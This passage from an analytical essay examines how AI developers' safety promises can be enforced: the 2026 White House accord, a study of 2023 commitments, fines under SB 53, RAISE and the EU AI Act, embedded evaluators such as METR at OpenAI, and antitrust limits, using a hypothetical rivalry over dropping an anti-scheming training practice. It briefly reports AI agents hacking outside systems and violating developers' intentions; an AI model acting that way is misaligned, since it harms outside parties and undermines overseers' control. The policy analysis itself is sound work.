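*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct. Altman went further than the other two and said that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators. A general endorsement of slowing down is almost impossible to break, because nobody has said what "slow" means. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise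 their proposals would look like a bid to write the rules in their own favour.

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino, it calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
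- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If the accord worked as intended, a company that dropped a safety practice would have to explain itself to its board, but not necessarily to its rivals or the public. The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

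The government's other arrangement with developers is harder for outsiders to judge, and they cannot shame a company for breaking terms they have not seen. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which federal agencies review the most advanced models. In September a coalition complained in a letter published by ARI (2026) that the framework was not public.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he proposed a law that would require all the leading developers to admit them. The law would also cover risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of development. Anthropic had already delayed training its next model by six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay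 applied to the first stage of training and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay without a matching promise from anyone, which is better evidence than any endorsement that the delay benefits a developer by reducing its own risk. But Anthropic described the 14-day wait as experimental, so it could drop it without breaking a promise.

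### How companies kept the promises of 2023

The Biden White House had obtained similar promises in 2023, with no penalty for breaking them either. Fifteen companies made eight commitments that year, on topics such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from each of the 16 companies up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

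The average company satisfied just over half of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. But every company had published something about what its models could do, which also helps sell them.

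A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Wang and colleagues gave a point only when they found public evidence, and the companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments. A company may protect its weights well and have good reasons not to say how. Some high scores are equally uninformative, because companies that made no audio or images automatically met most of the requirements for labelling them. The scores also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

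The results are more useful as a warning to anyone drafting the next agreement. After more than a year, a research team with hundreds of documents often could not tell whether a company had kept its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments set a specific goal, define what evidence would show that a company has met it, and require the company to publish that evidence. Without these terms, neither Aster nor anyone else who might punish Birch could tell whether Birch had broken the agreement.

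### What a fine can do

A regulator can fine Birch without training a model, so its threat avoids the problem that made Aster's doubtful. The threat also works the same way however much Aster fears scheming. In the two-developer model, Birch at s = 2 gains 5 by dropping the practice, so an expected fine of more than 5 in each round would deter it, even when Aster is at s = 8 and would never retaliate. If Birch has only a 50% chance of being caught, the fine has to be more than 10.

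California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report certain serious incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about these risks or how they manage them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawfare notes that provisions of both laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more.

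Neither law requires a particular method of training. Under SB 53, a developer can remove a practice from its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that the law basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The company may change the plan but may not violate it.

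For Aster and Birch, this means that California would punish a secret breach more readily than an open one. If Birch's framework said that it trained its agents with MONA, Birch would break the law by quietly training them the old way. It could avoid the fine by announcing the change, but Aster would then find out within weeks instead of waiting for an evaluator. Faster discovery makes Aster's own retaliation more effective, if Aster is willing to retaliate. But if the framework never mentioned MONA, Birch could probably drop it without telling anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same freedom, because their safety policies don't prescribe a training method.

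The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could cause serious harm across society, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act lists loss of control as one of these risks. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could still replace one training method with another, but it would have to be able to show that it was controlling the risk. A rival's breach would not remove that duty. If Aster and Birch both sold their agents in Europe, the law could therefore limit Aster's retaliation as well as Birch's cheating.

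The size of the fine matters a great deal. Suppose each unit in the two-developer model is worth $100 million. Birch then gains $500 million in a round by cheating, and a $1 million fine removes only 0.2% of that gain. A fine of 3% of turnover would cancel the gain if Birch's annual turnover were above about $17 billion and Birch were sure to be caught. If Birch had a 50% chance of escaping, its turnover would have to be above about $33 billion.

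Victims can also sue. Amodei argues in the second essay that a developer should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it has complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees, but thinks that liability is not enough on its own. One reason, which also limits self-interest, is that a company cannot pay for more harm than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

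### Evaluators, staff and customers

A company can be fined only if someone discovers its breach, and embedded evaluators are best placed to do that. METR's investigation at OpenAI shows what such evaluators can do and how much they depend on the company's goodwill. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and invited them back when they said that the data was incomplete. METR took no payment but accepted credits for using OpenAI's models.

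OpenAI also set the period the investigators would study, could remove any non-public information from their report, and allowed them to quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning. METR stated that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. But it also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. This is a serious weakness in exposure as a punishment, because an evaluator that embarrasses its host too badly may lose access to that company and to others. It therefore has a reason to be gentle, just as Aster has a reason not to retaliate.

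A law that required developers to admit evaluators would largely remove this problem, because a company could no longer punish a harsh report by refusing the next visit. An agreement between rivals could help in the same way if it specified in advance who the evaluator would be and what they must tell the other parties. According to The Decoder, METR has also asked companies to log cases in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions, and to have the worst ones investigated in depth. METR had already documented dozens of such cases across the major AI companies.

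Employees can punish a company by leaving. ABC News reports that the September endorsements came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. The resignation shows how much attention one departure can attract, although it was not a response to a broken promise. Recruits can apply similar pressure by turning down less careful companies, as Amodei describes. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much recruits care. Employees also know about breaches that outsiders cannot see. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

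Customers are less likely to punish a breach. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customers' data or the products they use, so most had no direct reason to leave. In the story of Aster and Birch, customers reward the breach because Birch's new agent is better at long jobs. To punish Birch, they would have to care more about a hidden risk than the better agent.

### What antitrust law allows competitors to do

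Developers might prefer to punish a developer that cheats together, but this could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face government lawsuits, criminal charges, and claims by injured parties for three times their losses.

Good intentions do not excuse an agreement to compete less. A society of professional engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable. Courts are more lenient towards safety standards that competitors set through a fair process and that benefit customers. An agreement to use a safer training method might qualify as such a standard, but an agreement to release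 models more slowly looks more like a limit on output, which courts view with great suspicion.

The government has reason to be suspicious when competitors cooperate, because they can also do so to avoid a costly precaution. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting to such an agreement.

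Companies that jointly punish another company risk breaking antitrust law. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. It held that the boycott would be illegal even if the copying was wrong. Aster can usually decide by itself to stop renting computing capacity to Birch, as in the earlier example of retaliation in another field. But if the eleven other companies with safety policies agreed to cut Birch off, they might be running an illegal boycott. Each could still lawfully drop its own safety practice. Antitrust law may therefore discourage a punishment that would leave everyone's models as safe as before, while allowing one that makes them riskier.

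The companies disagree about how much this matters. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. He is right about anything OpenAI can do alone, including admitting evaluators, but limits that several companies agree on are a harder case. If a law imposed those limits, companies could comply without agreeing among themselves.

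### Objections to relying on regulators

Developers often ask for regulation. In June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That month it also proposed a federal framework that would build on state laws (Khan, 2026). A company might make such requests because it wants to be careful but fears being careful alone, or because it wants to burden its rivals.

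OpenAI has given critics some reason to suspect the second motive. In August, a month after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that tougher rules could help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The $500 million revenue threshold is meant to protect small companies, though Lawfare reports that startups dispute that it spares them extra work. The objection is weaker for a rule against dropping an anti-scheming practice, which would mainly bind the few companies at the frontier, including OpenAI.

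Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees more danger in leaving the industry to police itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it down. The same suspicion applies to any rule the leading developers help to write, so it is no reason to prefer private agreements to public ones.

In practice, regulators may not act. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures, and state prosecutors have limited staff and many other cases. A legal case could easily last longer than the four quarters Aster has to discover a breach at s = 2, although a large enough fine can deter even if it comes late. Regulators may also not know what happens inside a company. SB 53's duty to report incidents mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so it may not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody.

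American and European regulators also have little power over a developer that neither operates nor sells its models in their territory. Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian rivals, above all China, allows. Within that lead, a fine can stop Birch from overtaking Aster by cheating, but neither a fine nor Aster's threat to drop its own practice would stop a Chinese developer from overtaking both.
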